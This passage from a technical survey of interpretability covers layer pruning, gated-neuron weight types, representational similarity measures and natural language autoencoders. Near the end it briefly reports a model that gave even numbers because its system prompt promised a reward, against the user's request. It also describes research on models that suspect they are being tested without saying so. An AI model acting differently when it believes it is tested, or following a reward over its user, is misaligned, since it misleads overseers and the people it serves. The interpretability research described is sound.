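The cosine method is still useful here, since it beat perplexity and took a small fraction of the time. The winning method had an advantage because it chose layers using training questions from the same eight benchmarks. When it used general web text instead, its average fell to 50.2 percent, while the cosine method stayed near 60 percent whatever text it used. The cosine may therefore be the better choice for making a smaller general-purpose model whose future tasks are unknown, but a correlation of 0.15 is too weak to show what a layer does.

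Healing again made the choice of layers less important. With a quarter of the layers removed, even random deletion was competitive after retraining. With half removed, the accuracy-based method scored 42, the cosine method 31, and random deletion 21, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

### Reasoning tasks

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers hurt Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene. They suggested that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B. When they chose which layers to delete by loss of accuracy instead of by cosine, the model still scored over 75 percent on HellaSwag after losing 22 percent of its layers, and it could lose two layers with little harm on GSM8K.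 Some of the apparent need for every layer therefore came from using the cosine to choose them.

Removing layers does more damage to longer reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, fell to nearly zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of a single layer as a collapse in one passage and as largely harmless in another, but losing two or three was clearly too much. The full model did better when it could write more reasoning, while the shortened ones hardly improved. Another model with one layer missing found the right prime number for a problem, then kept repeating the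 same statement about it.

Training on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore this ability. Deleting the deepest layers or merging neighboring ones also disrupted it, so choosing layers by cosine isn't the only cause of the loss. The results show that a layer can have a high cosine, look dispensable on MMLU and still be necessary for a long calculation.

Men and colleagues had suspected that small errors accumulate when a model writes many tokens. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing layers can cause damage in a single step. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle could sharply reduce accuracy, so accumulation can't be the whole explanation. In programming tasks, removing certain layers made models fail to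 track open parentheses.

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, using Block Influence to choose them, and retrained the shortened model on the full model's answers. It regained nearly 90 percent of the full model's performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks that require writing. Retraining a shortened version on GSM8K problems raised its GSM8K score from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the full model.

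*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) explains high cosines the same way as the example with lengths 10 and 3, in that one layer's change is usually small compared with the running vector. It also shows Qwen-2.5-7B giving correct answers after moderate pruning and incoherent, repetitive ones after heavier pruning.

### The three weights of a gated neuron

Block Influence treats everything a layer adds as one vector, but much of that vector is the sum of contributions from individual neurons. Besides attention, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. In OLMo-7B, each layer's MLP has 11,008 neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) studies gated neurons, the kind found in most recent open models.

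A gated neuron has three weight vectors, each with as many entries as the running vector. Two of them are reading weights: the linear input weight w_in and the gate weight w_gate. Their dot products with the running vector measure how strongly two directions are present in it. The third is the output or writing weight, w_out, which sets the direction the neuron adds. If x is the running vector after rescaling, the neuron adds

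Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The gate is open when w_gate · x is clearly positive and almost shut when it is very negative. For slightly negative values, Swish is slightly negative too.

If the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is 2, Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the neuron adds about 5.7 times w_out. If the input reading is −2 instead, it subtracts the same amount. If the gate reading is −1 and the input reading is 2, Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so the neuron subtracts about 0.54 times w_out.

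A neuron with activation c adds c times its writing weight, c × w_out, to the running vector. This changes the vector's dot product with a reading weight w_in by c × (w_in · w_out). When c is positive, the neuron therefore increases the vector's component along w_in if the cosine between w_in and w_out is positive, and reduces it if the cosine is negative. As with a context vector and an unembedding vector, a stretch can change the size of this cosine but not its sign.

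### Six types of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by two cosines, with a cutoff of 0.5. The last column gives each type's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

| Type | cos(w_in, w_out) | cos(w_gate, w_out), ignoring its sign | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.2% |
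| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

The sign of the gate cosine doesn't matter because reversing both w_in and w_out changes it without changing what the neuron does.

If a direction represents "review" as the next token, enrichment and depletion neurons both respond to it, but enrichment neurons add more of it and depletion neurons remove some. In the conditional types, the gate responds to something else, such as whether a verb is likely to come next, and determines whether the neuron acts. In a proportional-change neuron, the gate reads the same direction that the neuron writes, and the input reading determines how much the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal-output neuron writes a direction that it doesn't read.

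Chance can't explain the large cosines, because the cosine between two random vectors of OLMo-7B's size (4,096 entries) rarely falls outside −0.05 to 0.05. By that standard, many neurons labeled "orthogonal output" aren't close to orthogonal. One that the paper gives as an example has a cosine of −0.41 between its gate and writing weights. Gerstner and Schütze found that the cosines of these neurons don't cluster around zero, and that many of the neurons lean toward enrichment or depletion.

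The study covers 12 models from six families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In every model, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Also in every model, conditional enrichment neurons are the most common type among the early-middle-layer neurons that write to a direction they read. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. Depletion neurons are rare and occur mostly in the last few layers. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the middle and later layers.

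The pattern may not apply to older designs. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found depletion-like neurons mainly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early neurons add related facts, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that late neurons remove information not needed for the next token. This interpretation fits the distribution across layers, but the cosines alone don't test it.

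### What the weights leave out

Weights don't show which running vectors a model forms on real text. For example, neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B counts as a depletion neuron because its writing weight has a cosine of −0.85 with w_in. The writing weight points toward the unembedding vector of "again", and both reading weights point away from that vector. The two reading weights are similar, so their readings should usually have the same sign.

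Gerstner and Schütze (2026) checked this in *GLUScope*, their paper on a tool for inspecting gated neurons, by running the model on about 20 million tokens. In 67.7 percent of cases, the gate reading was positive and the input reading was negative, which they had not expected from the weights. In these cases, the neuron makes "again" less likely, often where the next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

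Both readings were negative in 17 percent of cases. The strongest of these often came where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once". Swish is slightly negative just below zero, so it turns a gate reading of −1 into −0.27. With an input reading of −2, the product is −0.27 × −2 = 0.54, so the neuron adds to "again" when "again" is already somewhat present. A neuron labeled as depletion can thus strengthen an existing prediction.

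Two reading weights can also share a meaning even when the cosine between them is near zero. If w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1) and the direction for "well" is (1, 1), the two weights are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with "well". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. The neuron has a strong positive activation only when both readings are positive, which makes it more selective than a neuron with two identical reading weights. A weight vector may also combine several meanings. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) therefore splits a neuron's gate and output weights into parts and checks those parts against activations on 2 million tokens.

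### Tests of the labels

Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron of each type in detail. The enrichment neuron behaved as its label suggests. Its weights point to "review", with cosines of 0.71 between input and output and 0.50 between gate and output, and it activated most strongly after the description of an e-book, just before the word "Reviews". But they picked all six neurons from the last four layers because they expected them to be easy to interpret, so these examples are weak evidence about the early-middle layers, where conditional enrichment is most common. They also describe some neurons from layer 4, including one that responds to "Italy" and has weights related to Italy and Rome, but they call that analysis "quick and dirty".

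*GLUScope* compares many neurons in OLMo-7B and finds that those with a higher cos(w_in, w_out) tend to have positive gate readings less often. The cosine is therefore related to how neurons behave on real text, but this correlation doesn't show that enrichment neurons enrich anything useful.

Showing that would take ablations, in which researchers switch neurons off and measure the loss in the model's performance. Gerstner and Schütze planned such experiments in 2025 but had not yet reported any. Switching off one neuron at a time may not be enough. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of a single neuron's effect on reasoning are not reproducible and often differ even in sign. The estimates become stable only for groups of about 100 neurons. A better test would be to switch off a large group of conditional enrichment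 neurons in the early-middle layers and compare the result with switching off equally many other neurons from the same layers. If the proposed explanation is right, switching off the conditional enrichment neurons should impair the model's recall of facts such as the capital of Ireland more than switching off the others.

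## Different models, and people, given the same input

A cosine between a neuron's reading and writing weights is meaningful because both vectors use the coordinates of the same residual stream. Two different models don't share coordinates, so to support a claim that they share an understanding of some texts, researchers usually check whether the same texts are close together and the same texts are far apart in both models, for instance whether "cat" is near "dog" and far from "car" in each.

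### Comparing arrangements

Cosine similarity is only defined for vectors with the same number of entries, so it can't compare GPT-2's 768-entry vectors with Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-entry vectors. Even when two models' vectors have the same number of entries, those entries don't correspond. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* that one can rotate all the vectors in a model's residual stream by rotating the weights that write to it, so no single entry has a special meaning. If a model's vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and a rotated copy of the model has (0, 1), the cosine between them is 0, even though the two models don't differ in substance.

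Models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Klabunde and colleagues therefore compared only the activation at the last token of a fixed prompt, which every model uses to predict the next token.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids comparing vectors across systems:

1. Within each system, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, for example as 1 minus the cosine.
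2. List these values for both systems, with the pairs in the same order.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists, usually a rank correlation.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA3-70B with human similarity ratings was of this kind.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead. Let X be a table with one model's vectors for n inputs, one per row, and Y the same for another model, after subtracting each model's average vector. Then

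CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between inputs in each model, if one reads each table as a single long list. So CKA is itself a cosine, taken between two lists of similarities.

Suppose three models have these vectors for four words:

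| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| dog | (2, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| car | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| bus | (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 |

Model B separates animals from vehicles, and Model C separates words beginning with "ca" from the rest. Model A does both but spreads the words further apart by meaning than by spelling. For A and B, YᵀX is (8, 0), so the numerator of their CKA is 64. The denominator is √(16² + 4²) × 4, or about 66, which gives a CKA of 0.97.

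| Models compared | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.24 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0 |

Rotating a model's vectors or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change either measure, but stretching them along only some directions does, even when the next layer could undo the stretch. For example, dividing the first entry of every vector in Model A by 4 swaps its CKA scores, to 0.24 with B and 0.97 with C.

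The choice of measure also matters in real models. Klabunde and colleagues compared 11 open models with about 7 billion parameters, using four measures that all ignore rotation and uniform scaling. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the measures' rankings of model pairs had an average correlation of only 0.35. Falcon, for example, differed from the other models much more on two of the measures than on the other two. On programming tasks, the average correlation was 0.65. Similarity on the commonsense test correlated only weakly with similarity on the programming tasks (0.34 on average).

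### When predictions determine the vectors

If two models assign the same probability to every token after every text, then a single reversible linear map turns one model's last-layer context vectors into the other's, provided that the vectors have the same number of entries, M, in both models and that one of the models meets a diversity condition. Earlier researchers proved this theorem, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews it.

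The reason is that probabilities reveal dot products. For any token y and a fixed reference token z,

log p(y|x) − log p(z|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(z))

where f(x) is the context vector and g gives the unembedding vectors. Choosing M tokens gives M equations for the M unknown entries of f(x). The diversity condition requires the differences g(y) − g(z) to cover all M dimensions, which gives the equations exactly one solution, and it requires the same of the context vectors. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it can easily meet the condition.

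Once the unembedding vectors are fixed, the probabilities therefore determine the context vectors. The unembedding vectors themselves can change only by reversible linear maps and shifts if the predictions are to stay the same, but these changes can alter cosines. Because such a map may stretch the vectors, two models with identical predictions can have a low CKA. The theory instead uses the mean canonical correlation, which finds the best-matching directions in two sets of vectors and averages their correlations. It equals 1 when a reversible linear map connects the sets.

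Separately trained models almost never make identical predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical predictions aren't enough, at least when one measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over texts of

Σ p(y|x) × log(p(y|x) / p′(y|x))

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens. Standard training works, in effect, by reducing the KL divergence between the data and the model.

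Their proof is easiest to picture with an image classifier whose label vectors lie on a circle. Each photo's vector is closest in direction to the vector of its own label. In a second classifier, some labels have swapped positions on the circle, and the vectors of their photos have moved with them. Lengthening all the label vectors pushes the probability of the top label toward 1 in both classifiers, so the KL divergence between their predictions shrinks toward 0. However, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

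Nielsen and colleagues found a similar swap between two classifiers they trained on the same ten kinds of object. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The classifiers performed about equally well, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so this example shows the mechanism in models with quite different predictions. Their vectors also had only two entries, which limits how labels can be arranged.

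### A distance that counts unlikely tokens

KL divergence misses such differences because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose one model gives an implausible token a probability of 10⁻⁵ and another gives it 10⁻⁹. This token adds only about 0.0001 to the divergence, although the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 9.2. Most tokens are implausible after any given text, so most of the equations that determine a context vector have almost no effect on the divergence.

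*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* replaces it with the distance between the models' scores, or logits. If u(x) lists a model's scores for all tokens after text x, minus their average, then

squared logit distance = average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

and the paper proves that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − squared logit distance / (M × μ)

Here μ is the variance of one model's scores along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. With M = 50, μ = 2 and a squared distance of 5, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.95.

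A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some value τ, but the limit is

squared logit distance ≤ 4 × (log τ)² / τ × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor before the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.0001 would guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 2,300, which is useless in practice.

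The difference matters in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to recognize both the kind of bird in an image and an attribute such as the color of its crest. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the kind of bird. The experiment then tested whether linear probes could predict the attribute, one of 33, from each model's vectors.

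| Model | Kind of bird correct | Attribute correct | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would get 3 percent of the attributes right, so the student trained on KL divergence had lost nearly all the attribute information a linear probe could use, even though it named the birds as well as its teacher did. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unlikely labels, because the students trained on logit distance also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The researchers haven't yet repeated the test on language models.

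### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Under the theorems, models with similar predictions can have very different vectors. But trained models often arrange inputs in similar ways, even when one learned from images and the other from text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

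The argument for convergence is that a photo and its caption both depend on the same scene, so a model that learns enough about either kind of data has to represent the structure of the world behind it. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models' representations to differ. Larger models are also more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one.

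Huh and colleagues measured agreement using mutual nearest neighbors. For each photo, they found the k nearest photos by the vision model's vectors and the k captions nearest to its own caption by the language model's vectors. The score is the share of neighbors that match, averaged over all photos. If three of the ten photos nearest to a harbor photo have captions among the ten nearest to its caption, the harbor photo scores 0.3.

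Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. On Wikipedia images and captions, language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. As related evidence, Huh and colleagues cite other researchers who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map and got good answers to questions about images. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that two senses may not carry the same information, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its color.

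*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) adds some theoretical support. It considers a family of models that learn by predicting one representation from another, and proves that their representations of two kinds of data are the same up to a rotation if both kinds depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Ordinary language models don't train on such pairs, and the paper suggests this is one reason they align only partly with vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models also agree on subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

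### Retests against chance

Two unrelated sets of vectors can have a high CKA. If each set varies equally in d directions, their CKA over n inputs is about d / (n + d). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 when d is 256 and 0.8 when d is 4,096. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have entries, so the CKA expected by chance is usually lower. But larger models can still look more alike merely because their vectors have more entries.

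*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies this problem and another caused by model depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which would be higher than a typical score even if all the similarity were due to chance.

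Their correction uses a baseline of mismatched pairs. They shuffle the captions so that images are paired with the wrong ones, recompute the score for all pairs of layers, and again take the maximum. Repeating this many times gives a threshold that scores from mismatched pairs rarely exceed. They set scores below the threshold to 0 and rescale the others, keeping 1 as the maximum. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure and applies each shuffle to all layers of a model at once, which breaks the link between the models while preserving the links among each model's own layers.

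After the correction, the trend toward convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbors remained well above chance, but agreement about the distances between neighbors did not. A vision model and a language model may thus both place a harbor near a ship but differ in how near. For mutual nearest neighbors, the chance level in a single comparison is k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on the width of the vectors. With k = 10 neighbors and n = 1,024 items, it is about 1 percent.

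Even this measure depends on the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) expanded the set of Wikipedia items from 1,024 toward a million and found that the link between language performance and agreement weakened. This is probably because an item's nearest neighbors in a small set share only its general subject, while in a set of a million they must also match its details. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the link still holds for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Agreement between vision and language models remains far below agreement between two models of the same kind.

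### Similar activations and different answers

Models that agree on which inputs are similar could still use that information differently. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* with 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 questions, 200 each on math, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The researchers computed CKA from the activations at the last token of the question. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

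| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Questions that 0 to 4 of the 14 models answered correctly | 0.897 |
| Questions that 10 to 14 models answered correctly | 0.830 |
| Earlier layers | 0.875 |
| Later layers | 0.274 |
| Trained models, all questions | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, all questions | 0.864 |

The models' representations were thus more alike on the questions they tended to get wrong. CKA was also higher on questions where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on questions where they gave the same answer (0.906). This is good evidence against treating a high CKA as a sign of shared reasoning.

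The size of the difference between hard and easy questions is less certain. It was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 for math. These average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all questions are pooled. Any model can distinguish a math problem from a science question, so part of the 0.067 could come from hard and easy questions having different mixtures of subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that math is an exception because few methods lead to a correct answer, but they say this explanation still needs testing.

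The paper interprets the drop in CKA from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones as a sign that models process input alike but produce output differently. The later layers begin where a probe can first predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. All the activations come from before the model writes anything, so the experiment doesn't cover reasoning that a model writes out. The paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. A low CKA wouldn't prove that two models reason differently, since stretching activations along some directions can lower it without changing the information they contain.

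In another test, Usama and Chang examined whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model's activations was right 66 percent of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so little information carried over. They then removed the directions the probe relied on, and only 1.5 percent of answers changed. But only five questions were answered correctly by all 14 models, which left little to test. With a looser criterion and eight models, 5.5 percent of answers changed. Usama and Chang conclude that the models hardly use the shared information. However, a probe for correctness may detect how hard a question is, and a model could represent difficulty without needing it to choose an answer.

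The most important result for interpreting CKA is that models with random weights had a higher average CKA than trained ones. They also scored higher on the nearest-neighbor measure. Two questions with many words in common can have similar activations even in a transformer that has learned nothing. Shuffling the questions wouldn't reveal this, because the two models' activations are related through the shared text. Comparisons of two language models therefore need an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one. Images and captions don't overlap this way in their raw form, so agreement between vision and language models is more informative in this respect.

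### Models and people

RSA can also compare a model with people, using their ratings of words in place of activation vectors. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) took 766 nouns and verbs from spoken Mandarin stories. Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated each word on ten dimensions: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive.

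Each dimension then had a list of 766 ratings. For people and for each model, the researchers computed 1 minus the cosine between every two lists, which gives 45 values for the ten dimensions. They then correlated each model's values with the human ones. GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlation. Animacy was distinct from the other dimensions in the models' ratings, whereas space was the most distinct in the human ratings.

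Hong and colleagues also had recordings of brain activity from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons. One speaker told eight stories in the scanner, and 22 people later listened to the recordings while being scanned. The researchers used the word ratings to predict part of the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity, after accounting for the sounds of speech.

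Ratings from people and from all five models predicted the listeners' brain activity better than random ratings did, with no significant difference in overall strength. The ratings differed in which dimensions predicted activity in which brain regions. The newer GPT models came closer to the human pattern than GPT-3.5 did, but only in some respects. Hong and colleagues name animacy, emotion and socialness as the main differences, and suggest that people learn these partly from bodily and social experience.

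The evidence is strongest for animacy and emotion. Animacy had the largest distance between the models' patterns and the human one. Emotion had the least overlap and didn't improve from older to newer models, though it was the only dimension that people and models rated on a scale from −6 to 6. The evidence is less clear for socialness, because the models' socialness ratings predicted something beyond the human ratings only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, while causality ratings did so for three models.

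None of this directly concerns the models' internals, because Hong and colleagues used similarity ratings that the models generated, which can differ from the similarity of their activations. The brain data come from a single speaker, and all five models are much less advanced than current ones.

### Removing the effect of a shared prompt

Giving two systems the same input makes their outputs more alike. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* measures this effect in 51,240 stories that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from 10,248 prompts. The study describes each story by 213 features, such as who narrates it, whether it has a single climax and how fully it resolves its conflict. The distance between two stories is the average difference across these features.

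If every model sets a story in the first person because the prompt requires it, the stories look alike without showing any habit that the models share. As its matched-prompt baseline, the study uses another model's stories for the three most similar prompts in the collection, which an embedding model picks by cosine. It then computes

index = (matched-prompt distance − same-prompt distance) / matched-prompt distance

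If stories from the same prompt differ by 0.30 on average and stories from matched prompts by 0.50, the index is 0.40. The actual index averaged 0.409, so stories from the same prompt were about 41 percent closer than stories from matched prompts.

The index depends on how similar the matched prompts are. When each prompt was matched only with the closest other prompt, and only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.75, the index fell to 0.250 for the 690 prompts that qualified. With a minimum of 0.80, it was 0.174 for 383 prompts. Some decline is inevitable, because a matched prompt identical to the original would give an index of about 0. These subsets also have a different mix of prompts from the full collection, so the decline isn't due to closer matching alone.

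A habit common to all five models, such as a preference for tidy endings, would reduce both distances and largely cancel out of the index. The index therefore mostly measures similarity tied to the particular prompt, including both the prompt's explicit demands and any tendency of the models to fill its gaps in the same way. According to the study, a positive index should not be treated as a trait of the models independent of prompts. Testing for general habits would require human stories written from the same prompts, which the collection lacks.

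The index also depends on how the features are measured. For 40 prompts and 14 features, the study's author revised the values after reading the stories, and the index fell from 0.380 to 0.187. The original and revised values agreed in 85.5 percent of stories on the narrator's grammatical person, but in only 28.5 percent on how much initiative the protagonist takes.

Matched inputs could also make comparisons of activations stricter. Any two models can easily look similar on a set of questions that ranges across math, science and everyday life. Researchers could instead use sentence pairs like those in PAWS, which have nearly the same words but often different meanings. If two trained models arranged many such sentences similarly, and untrained models did not, the similarity would be much harder to attribute to the input alone.

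## Explanations checked by reconstructing the model's activation

If a written description of an activation contains enough information, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses this idea to check explanations of a language model's internals. It turns an activation into text, turns the text back into a vector, and scores the text by how close that vector is to the original activation. Both vectors belong to the same layer of the same model, so they share coordinates, unlike vectors from different models, and their cosine can be computed directly.

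Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at Anthropic and described them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA writes sentences about an activation, whereas the logit lens lists likely tokens. These sentences can describe anything from the topic of a text to a plan for the next line of a poem. A close reconstruction shows that the sentences contain information about the activation, but it is harder to establish that they are true.

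### From an activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the language model being studied. The first, the target model, stays fixed and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program replaces that token's input-token vector with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes an explanation in four or five short passages.

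The third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map plus a constant vector then turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The reconstructor never receives the original text, so its only information about the original activation comes from the explanation.

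Plain copies of the target model can't do this. The verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers. The first explanations therefore imitate guesses that Claude made from the text alone.

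The main training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of activations from the target model.
2. Have the verbalizer write explanations of them.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation into a vector, and compute its squared distance from the original activation.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that explanations with a small distance become more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance further.

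A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start. Without a warm start, some early runs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved, because the score doesn't measure whether an explanation is readable or true.

### Squared distance, cosine and variance explained

Training compares an activation h with its reconstruction r, both as vectors of length 1. The squared distance between them is therefore 2(1 − cos(h, r)), so reducing the distance raises the cosine. For example, if h = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the squared distance is 0.8.

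Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − r‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the average activation. A value of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than giving the average activation every time.

This scale corrects for the crowding of activations. Suppose two random activations have an average cosine of 0.5. The squared length of m is then about 0.5, and a reconstructor that always pointed in the direction of m, whatever the explanation, would reach an average cosine of 0.71. The activations' average squared distance from m is also 0.5, so explaining 70 percent of the variance requires an average squared distance of 0.15 between reconstruction and activation, or a cosine of about 0.93.

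Variance explained was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. By the end of training, it had reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The explanations also became more useful for predicting known facts about the text or the model's behavior. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained but did best on four of the five tests, so higher variance explained doesn't mean better explanations when the target models differ.

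### Editing an explanation to steer the model

One way to test an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits several times, as if the model had planned the rhyme.

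They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. If d is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they replaced the activation h at the line break with

h + α × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

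The vector d might have made mouse-related words more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference, odd numbers became more common. A random vector had less effect. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

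Both experiments are evidence that the reconstructor turns differences in wording into directions that the model uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this does not confirm that the explanation describes the original state correctly. Adding d may work like adding a sentence about penalties to the prompt, in which case the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain outputs. The edits also test only a few words of the explanation, not every claim in it.

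### Unspoken suspicions and a hidden motive

Anthropic wants to know when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built inputs that should strengthen or weaken it. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted the model as suspicious in a transcript if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test.

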